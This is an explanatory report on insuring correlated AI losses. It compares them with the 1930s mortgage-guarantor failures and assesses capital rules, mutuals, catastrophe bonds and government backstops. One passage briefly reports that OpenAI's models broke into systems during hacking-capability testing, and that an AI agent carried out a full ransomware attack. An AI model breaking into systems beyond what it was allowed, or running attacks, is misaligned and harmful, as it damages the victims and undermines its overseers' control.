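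Some contracts are more generous. In its IPO filing, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of others without an upper limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). But these promises depend on Anthropic's ability to pay. Anthropic also warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance available, and its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company could probably cover one customer's losses, but it might be unable to cover those of thousands at once.

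An AI insurer's recoveries are likely to be smaller than the mortgage guarantors' to begin with, and least reliable after a shared failure. The surety companies of the 1920s had the same reliability problem with lenders that had promised to reimburse them.

The size of an AI claim is also harder to predict. A guarantor's loss on a mortgage could not be much more than the loan plus interest and legal costs. CSIS says that losses from false AI output have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund an Air Canada chatbot invented, to $1.5 billion, for a settlement by Anthropic. This overstates the range because Anthropic's settlement was over copied books. Another CSIS example, a $110 million defamation case against Google, gives the amount claimed, not an amount paid. But even if claims ranged only from $1,000 to $1 million, an insurer would be very unsure of their average cost.

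### Demands for cash and falling prices

The guarantors needed cash to repay investors whose loans fell due, even if the mortgaged building was still valuable. An AI insurer does not hold its customers' savings and owes nothing until one of them has a covered loss. Liability lawsuits often take years, so the insurer has time to sell investments or raise capital. Cyber claims must be paid sooner because a customer may need money for investigators within days and for lost income within months.

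Customers without losses can still cancel their policies and ask for part of their premiums back, as National Surety's did in 1933. But an insurer normally keeps a reserve for the unused part of the premiums it has collected, whereas a mortgage guarantor had already lent or passed on the investor's money. AI insurers are therefore much less likely to fail from a lack of cash alone than the guarantors were.

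In the 1930s, foreclosed buildings pushed down the prices of other buildings, which left more borrowers owing more than their property was worth. Henry Hoagland, a member of the federal board that oversaw the housing programmes, wrote in 1935 that such processes "feed upon themselves". The nearest equivalents in AI insurance are a publicised attack that other criminals copy and a successful lawsuit that encourages more people to sue, but a claim against one AI user does not make another user's model fail.

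Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors abandoned the industry. The scenario is speculative, and most of the cost would be lost growth, which AI policies do not cover. Such a downturn could still hurt insurers by lowering the value of their investments just as claims arrived. The guarantors had this problem with the mortgages they owned, but most general insurers hold mainly bonds, so a fall in technology shares would hurt them less.

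### Fast repairs and fast attacks

In the 1930s, buildings took years to recover their value, but an AI provider can often replace a faulty model within hours. This faster recovery makes accidental faults easier to insure, particularly outages that end before the policy's waiting period does.

Repairs help less when attackers exploit a flaw before customers install the fix. According to the Gallagher Re analysis, the time between a software vulnerability being disclosed and first being used in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. If a company takes a week to install a fix, attackers have more than six days to exploit the flaw. A provider can avoid this delay for a model on its own servers, but many companies themselves run the software that connects the model to their data and tools.

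Finding the cause of a failure can also take longer than fixing it. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had moved through its systems for nearly four days. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken in while it was testing their hacking ability. CSIS reports no theft of customer data and no substantial harm. But an insurer with claims from hundreds of companies might take days or weeks to learn that the claims had the same cause, and could keep selling policies in the meantime.

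A criminal can profit by using one flaw against many companies at once, whereas nobody could profit by making most of New York's borrowers default on the same day. AI may make such attacks cheaper. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber losses, notes that criminals used to need a team for a ransomware attack, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. The cost of the team limited how many attacks were worthwhile. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish after a person had chosen the target. If attacks become cheap enough, criminals may also target small businesses that were not worth the effort before.

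This difference makes accidents easier to insure and attacks harder. Insurers can roughly estimate the rate of accidents from past outages, but attackers change their methods when they find better ones.

### Whether a court finds fault

A guarantor had to pay if the borrower did not, whereas a liability insurer usually has to pay for its customer's AI mistake only if the customer was legally at fault or agrees to settle. Fault can be hard to prove. According to CSIS, British law mostly does not treat AI systems as products, so an injured person generally has to prove negligence, and courts have not yet settled what reasonable care with AI requires. In the EU, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised EU directive extends product liability to software and AI, but CSIS expects few successful claims under it this decade.

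These obstacles should reduce the average number of claims, but they may not make claims less correlated. Suppose the shared event in the worked example leads to lawsuits against 5,000 customers, each with a 30% chance of losing. If the outcomes are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 1,500 claims, give or take a few dozen. But if every case depends on the same question, such as whether it was negligent to use the model without checking its answers, one appeal court ruling could decide them all. The insurer would then have a 30% chance of paying all 5,000 claims and a 70% chance of paying none, although the average would still be 1,500.

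Many liability policies pay for the customer's lawyers, even when the customer wins. At $50,000 a case, defending 5,000 lawsuits would cost $250 million. The insurer in the example has only $126 million of premiums and capital, so it could be ruined even if none of its customers lost. A fault requirement also does not limit claims on cyber policies that cover the customer's own lost income.

### One city and one line of business

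The guarantors depended almost entirely on New York real estate. Many of the insurers that carry AI risk are large international companies that also cover cars, homes and factories. Leung and colleagues cite a ranking by analysts at the investment firm Evercore ISI that named Chubb, AIG, Zurich, AXA XL and Allianz as the most exposed to AI. A failure at a model provider would not increase claims for house fires, so the premiums and capital behind these insurers' other business could help pay AI claims.

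The size of the losses relative to insurers' capital is probably the most important difference between the two cases. Trout and colleagues think that AI catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. A $30 billion loss would be less than 4% of the world's $800 billion of reinsurance capital. In the 1930s, the mortgage guarantors' losses may have been about three times their industry's capital. An AI failure would have to cost insurers $2.4 trillion to reach the same ratio, even counting only reinsurers' capital.

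Diversification is weaker than this comparison suggests, because one AI failure can cause claims under several kinds of policy and in many countries. Cueto mentions research by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, which found that the 100 largest American companies reported 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019, partly because of AI. This research relies on what companies say about their risks, so it doesn't show how often losses occur together. But even if all AI-related lines suffered losses at once, most of the world's insurance business would be unaffected.

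An individual insurer can be much more concentrated. A small company might specialise in software or accounting firms, many of which use the same model. Leung and colleagues note that several AI products are surplus lines policies, which American customers buy from insurers not licensed in their state. State guaranty funds pay some claims against failed insurers, up to a cap, but generally do not cover these policies. Lloyd's has its own central fund for claims its members cannot pay, which gives their customers more protection. Outside Lloyd's, the customer of a failed surplus lines insurer would be in much the same position as a certificate holder in 1933.

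### What capital rules require

New York never tied a guarantor's capital to the amount it had guaranteed. The European Union's main insurance law, the Solvency II directive, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5%. If its capital falls below this level, it has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to restore the capital. An insurer that falls below a lower minimum and cannot recover within three months loses its licence. These deadlines leave regulators less room to be as lenient as New York was in 1931 and 1932.

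But the rule depends on an estimate of how bad a 1-in-200 year would be. For a hurricane, an insurer can use a model with thousands of simulated storms. Nobody has a comparable model of AI failures. In the worked example, the insurer expects 50 ordinary claims a year and knows that a failure at the model provider would add 5,000. Its estimate of a 1-in-200 year therefore depends heavily on the chance it assigns to such a failure. Its premiums cover the claims it expects.

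| Estimated yearly chance of the failure | Expected claims | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60 | about 70 | $10 million |
| 0.4% | 70 | about 73 | $3 million |
| 0.6% | 80 | about 5,050 | $4.97 billion |
| 1% | 100 | about 5,050 | $4.95 billion |

If the estimated chance is below 0.5%, or one year in 200, the failure has almost no effect on the capital required. The capital required even falls between the first two rows, because the insurer collects more in premiums for an event it does not have to survive. Just above 0.5%, the requirement jumps to nearly $5 billion.

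An insurer cannot tell from experience whether the yearly chance of a failure is above or below 0.5%. Ten years without a failure would be almost equally likely at 0.4% or 0.6%. To be 95% confident from a clean record alone that the chance is below 0.5%, the insurer would need nearly 600 years without a failure. Its managers therefore have to rely on judgment, and an estimate of 0.4% would save the insurer almost $5 billion of capital.

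The insurer could include its uncertainty in the estimate. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk is 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 2%, the average is 0.56%, so it should hold the full amount. If it used only the 0.2% figure, it would hold $10 million. Uncertainty about the courts can instead reduce the capital required. If the failure has a 1% yearly chance but there is only a 30% chance that courts would hold customers liable, the chance of having to pay 5,000 claims falls to 0.3%, and the rule no longer requires capital for them.

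Switzerland's solvency test is less sensitive to this threshold. It requires capital for the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so it counts events rarer than one in 200. With a 0.4% chance of failure, that average would be about 2,060 claims, and the insurer would need roughly $2 billion of capital. The insurer would still fail if the event happened, but a small change in the estimated chance would no longer remove nearly all of the required capital.

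European insurers calculate their capital requirement with a standard formula or with their own model, which a regulator must approve. The formula includes scenarios for catastrophes such as storms, fires and aviation accidents, but not for a failure at an AI provider. Insurers must also assess any important risks the formula leaves out, but an insurer with silent AI coverage may not realise that it is exposed to AI failures. American states apply set percentages to an insurer's premiums, reserves and investments, and add a charge for natural catastrophes but not for AI failures.

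These rules still make a repeat of 1933 less likely. They require insurers to hold capital against ordinary bad years, storms and investment losses, and all of that capital is available for AI claims. But such a rule might not have saved the guarantors. A regulator who estimated the 1-in-200 loss from their records in 1927 would have seen default rates of a few percent, and could reasonably have concluded that they had plenty of capital.

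### How far the comparison holds

A supporter of the comparison can point out that the basic mechanism does not depend on real estate. An insurer that sets its capital from experience in ordinary years will have too little for a common shock, whatever it insures. AI insurers depend on a handful of model providers, often do not know which customers use which model, and have almost no data for estimating the risk. They are in some ways worse off than the mortgage guarantors, because they have no buildings to sell, the shock could come within hours and from several countries, and somebody might cause it deliberately.

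A critic can reply that the guarantors failed in the worst depression in American history, and that they had one line of business in one city and no capital rule tied to their guarantees. AI policies have limits, insurers can change the terms every year, and the largest insurers have far more capital than any AI failure so far has required.

The comparison with the 1930s is weak for the insurance industry as a whole. An AI failure would have to be enormous, and also reach policies that insurers do not now associate with AI, to ruin insurers on the scale of 1933. The comparison is much stronger for individual companies. A small or specialised insurer could sell policies to hundreds of similar customers, report excellent results for years, and fail after one bad update or attack. Its customers would then lose their protection, as the certificate holders did, because so many of them needed it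 at once.

Leung and colleagues suggest a test of the view that dependence on a few models is the main obstacle to insuring AI. They would consider this view wrong if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses to insurers without significantly disrupting the insurance market. One such event would be useful evidence but would not settle the question. The CrowdStrike outage caused widespread losses that insurers absorbed easily, largely because their policies paid for only a small part of the damage. An AI failure with a similar result might mean that insurers can bear the risk, or only that their customers bore most of the losses.

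## Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops for correlated AI losses

An exclusion for upstream failures protects insurers but leaves their customers to bear the losses. The insurer in the worked example would need $4.95 billion of capital to cover in full a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year. AI developers, investors or taxpayers could provide some of that money, and most proposals combine these sources.

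| Arrangement | Who pays | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | AI developers, through premiums to an insurer they own | Commercial insurers offer too little cover |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who lose principal if a specified event occurs | Insurers have too little capital of their own |
| Layered scheme | The responsible company's insurer first, then the rest of the industry | One company and its insurer cannot pay for a catastrophe |
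| Government backstop | Taxpayers, once losses pass a set amount | Nobody else can find that much money in one year |

### The loss in the year of the event

The money a scheme needs depends on how many users one failure can harm. Xu and colleagues give an illustrative calculation in which a shared failure has a 1% chance of happening each year and costs every user $50,000. The expected loss is $500 per user a year, but in a year when the failure happens, the loss is $50,000 per user, a hundred times as much.

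| Users | Expected loss a year | Loss in the event year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 1 million | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 10 million | $5 billion | $500 billion |

The last row probably exaggerates the danger, since few ordinary consumers could lose $50,000 through an AI assistant. If the failure harmed only one user in ten, every figure in the table would fall by 90%, but the event-year loss would still be a hundred times the expected loss, because that ratio depends only on the 1% probability.

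After ten years without an event, an insurer that charged each user $500 and saved all of it would have a tenth of the money it needed. Selling more policies would not help. Xu and colleagues prove that an insurer with a very large portfolio is at least as likely to be ruined in a given year as the event is to occur, if its assets per policy stay below the average loss per policy in an event year.

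A government could charge the same $500, borrow whatever it lacked when the failure came, and repay the debt from later fees. The Federal Housing Administration's 1991 premium increase similarly spread past losses over later customers. A government's main advantage over a private insurer is that it can pay first and collect afterwards, which matters most in the lower rows of the table. Private insurers could probably bear a $5 billion loss, but $500 billion is more than 60% of the world's reinsurance capital.

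### An insurer owned by AI developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that the companies developing the most advanced models form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. The members would pay premiums into a common fund, which would pay out when one of them caused a catastrophe. Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and the employers of some other co-authors could also gain from the report's proposals.

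The model for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of American nuclear operators. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety practices. When one utility did not heed its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. An AI mutual could similarly pay for safety research that benefits every developer but that no single developer has enough reason to fund.

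A mutual would be better at preventing losses than at spreading them. It would have few members, and an attack that worked on all their models could produce claims against most of them at once. Nuclear operators, by contrast, have about 95 reactors between them, and an accident at one does not usually cause an accident at another.

A mutual would also insure the developers, not the businesses that use their models. Developers' standard contracts cap their liability, so the mutual would pay little of the customers' losses in the worked example unless those contracts or the law changed.

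### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond is safer for an insurer than a promise from another insurer because investors put their money in a trust at the start. It is also expensive, because every dollar of cover needs a dollar in the trust. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because storms have little effect on share prices. AI bonds would lack this advantage. Large AI companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. A failure bad enough to trigger an AI bond might also cause investors heavy losses on their shares, so they would presumably want a higher return.

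The bond also needs a clear trigger. An insurer and its investors could easily agree on whether a provider had been offline for 12 hours. Agreeing on which losses came from a model that kept running but gave bad advice would be much harder. A simple trigger avoids that dispute, but the bond might then pay too little, or nothing, when the insurer has large claims.

Some researchers hope that bond prices would reveal how likely an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Someone would still have to assess the risk before investors could price it.

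### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which private insurers did not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. For large commercial reactors, the Act now works as follows:

1. The operator's own insurance pays about the first $500 million. It comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk.
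2. If that is not enough, the operators of all the reactors contribute, regardless of who caused the accident. They pay nothing into this layer beforehand.
3. The operators' liability ends there. Congress has promised to review any larger accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public.

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion. It is probably now closer to $15 billion, because in 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so the industry would need more than six years to provide the full amount.

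CSIS describes the federal government as backing both private layers. This is true politically, but the Act does not set aside money for this third, federal layer or specify how much Congress must pay. Congress renewed the Act in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065.

The Act also simplifies legal disputes. The operator's insurance pays no matter which company was at fault, and in a serious accident the operator gives up most of its usual legal defences. AI users' insurers, by contrast, could spend years and a lot of money arguing over whether their customers were negligent.

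### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Hemenway (2026) recalls in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that standard commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001. Insurers usually charged nothing extra for it. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, and many insurers responded by excluding terrorism or sharply raising their prices. Trout notes that the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

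The withdrawal harmed businesses that had suffered no attack. Many bank loans required the borrower to have insurance, and Trout and colleagues report that the lack of cover halted major construction projects and grounded airlines. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring insurers back. Insurers have to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the government shares their losses. Under the terms Congress set in its 2019 renewal:

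- The Treasury secretary must certify the attack, and the industry's insured losses for the year must exceed $200 million.
- Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the programme includes.
- The government pays 80% of the losses above that, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
- The programme stops at $100 billion of losses a year.
- The programme expires at the end of 2027.

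In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending the federal terrorism insurance backstop through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension in September, but the two bills differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

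Suppose this law applied to AI failures, and the insurer in the worked example had $5.05 billion of claims. It would pay the first $20 million, which is 20% of its $100 million in premiums, and a fifth of the remaining $5.03 billion, for a total of about $1.03 billion. An insurer funded for independent losses has only $126 million, so it would fail even with the government paying 80% of claims above the first $20 million.

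The law would still make the cover much cheaper to provide. To survive, the insurer would need about $930 million of capital instead of $4.95 billion. At Aon's 8 to 10%, that capital would cost $7,400 to $9,300 a year per policy instead of $40,000 to $50,000, and some customers might be willing to pay the lower amount.

The existing programme would not pay for an accidental failure such as a bad model update. CSIS notes that the programme can cover a cyberattack, but only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism. A theft by an ordinary criminal who used one flaw to rob thousands of companies would probably not qualify.

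### Proposals for an AI backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop based on the nuclear scheme. It prefers this to the terrorism programme because the industry would have to pay a large amount before the government paid anything. It mentions a first layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, though it considers the order of payment more important than the amounts. The table applies the scheme, with an assumed pool of $20 billion, to a small loss and the three event-year losses from Xu and colleagues.

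| Total loss | Responsible company's insurer | AI industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $29.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $479.5 billion |

The industry would therefore pay for most of a moderate catastrophe, while taxpayers would pay for about 96% of the largest. The pool also depends on a handful of developers being able to raise $20 billion just after an AI disaster, when investors might be least willing to lend to them.

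CSIS proposes introducing the scheme in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state and federal officials would work out which losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress would decide how large the backstop should be only after these steps. The law would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. CSIS warns that without these definitions, years of litigation could follow, as happened when Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya attack.

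The April 2025 paper *Reinsuring AI* also proposes three tiers but divides the losses differently. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would pay for rare, extreme events. The pool would do more for frequent moderate losses than for a single shared failure, whose losses would fall mainly on the government.

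Trout's December 2025 article proposes starting with an insurance requirement instead of a public guarantee. The requirement would apply only to a few leading developers and to specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from a highly rated insurer. A developer could not use a captive (an insurer that it owns and that covers only itself), because it would still bear its own risk.

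Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail well before coverage reaches $2 billion. The requirement is partly meant to push developers into forming a mutual. If they did not, the government could make insurers form a joint underwriting association and share the risk. Trout expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would.

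A $2 billion policy would pay for only 40% of the smallest event in Xu and colleagues' table. Trout prefers a narrow requirement to a broad one with limits of about $100 million, because a broad one would mainly cover small, frequent accidents. A narrow requirement makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but it would do little for accountants or software firms whose insurers had excluded upstream failures.

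The recent American laws that CSIS describes cover reporting and verification, but not how to pay for AI losses. Illinois requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would require large developers to hire licensed verifiers. The nonprofit Fathom, which funded the CSIS report, developed the idea of licensed verifiers.

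China has moved closer to a public scheme. Government guidelines from March 2026 call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance in priority technologies. These are instructions from ministries, not a law that guarantees payment for a failure at an AI provider.

### Moral hazard and public subsidy

People with insurance may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. A backstop can make developers less careful about their models and insurers less careful about their customers. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The government charges no premium in advance, but it can later recover some of its payments through surcharges on commercial policies.

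In the worked example, the government's share under such a law would be about $4.02 billion in the year of the event. With a 1% yearly chance, a fair price for that promise would be about $40 million a year, or $4,000 per policy. If the government charged less, taxpayers would subsidise AI users and, indirectly, the companies whose models they buy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI harms that cross borders, warns that state-supported compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Such compensation might also encourage countries to attract AI companies with weaker rules.

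A government backstop for AI losses could have a cost even if the government never had to pay out. Companies could take more risk because the promise existed, and a promise to pay in a rare disaster has a value even in years without one. CSIS is therefore only partly right to argue that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists about AI insurance are correct.

The best reply is that governments already provide much of this protection for free. After a catastrophe, a government would be under great pressure to help the victims and rescue important companies, whatever it had said beforehand. A formal scheme would let it charge for that help and set conditions, such as security standards. Trout and colleagues point out that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. But the mortgage guarantors also made money until the event that ruined them, and no American nuclear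 accident has come close to using up the first layer, so this income doesn't show that the price was right.

The fee would encourage care only if it depended on each company's risk. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds such as the federal oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. A flat fee of $500 per AI user would have the same weakness. Developers who share one another's losses have a reason to watch one another, but a private layer of $500 million may be too small to change much by itself, since Anthropic's copyright settlement was three times as large.

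Capping developers' liability is similarly disputed. In a 2024 paper, Trout defends a cap because a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it has. If the law set the cap well above that amount and required insurance, victims could receive more than under unlimited liability. Trout also suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful. That may not be a disadvantage, since Trout argues in a later article that competition plausibly leads developers to deploy AI too quickly and too widely.

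### Pricing a catastrophe without a claims record

Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a serious shared failure is 0.2% or 2%. For a loss of $50,000 per user, the fair fee would be $100 a year in the first case and $1,000 in the second. A government that guessed wrong could charge ten times the fair fee or a tenth of it.

Nuclear insurance gives some reason to think that insurers can estimate the risk of rare accidents. A 1981 study that Trout cites worked backward from premiums and found that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Insurers had few accidents to learn from, but they could study how reactors might fail and send engineers to inspect each one.

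Trout thinks insurers generally cope well with dangers they have identified but cannot measure precisely, and badly with those they have not considered. Life insurers had modelled epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses, partly because courts rejected exclusions they had relied on. Insurers now know about the danger of an outage at an AI provider, but they may not know about some of the failures that arise when many agents interact.

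A layered scheme helps private insurers with this uncertainty because each knows the most it can lose, but it moves the uncertainty to the government instead of removing it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government charge developers a fee for this protection and spend the money on research that reduces their shared risks. His later article suggests that prediction markets could help set the fee, though he says they need considerable work first. Until a better method exists, the fee would largely be a political decision.

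### Whether insurance would make AI safer

Many of these proposals assume that insurers would make their customers more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better at this than the cyber insurers they studied. An insurer can easily find out a company's size and industry, but not how well it controls its AI. If two companies pay the same premium, the more careful one gets no reward. Competition makes this worse, because an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a cheaper rival.

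Trout accepts that pricing each company's risk will be very hard, but he argues that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do when they require more than a password to log in. Even a crude premium based on size would make developers pay something now for harm they might cause later, which could discourage them from deploying AI too widely. He also thinks a mutual could use the developers' own engineers to assess risks that outsiders don't understand.

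The nuclear example supports Trout's view of mutuals and specialist insurers. American Nuclear Insurers inspects a small number of plants and adjusts each operator's premium based on what its engineers find. It has a monopoly on the cover that operators must buy, so no rival can undercut it. A mutual for a few AI developers could work in much the same way, although its members would share an interest in keeping premiums low.

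Insurers that cover thousands of ordinary businesses are much more like cyber insurers, and for them Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is hard to answer. They can ask which model a customer uses and whether the customer has a backup, but they cannot repair the model. They could still compensate customers after an upstream failure if a backstop gave them enough money. Preventing the failure would depend on the model's provider and on any safety rules the government attached to its support.
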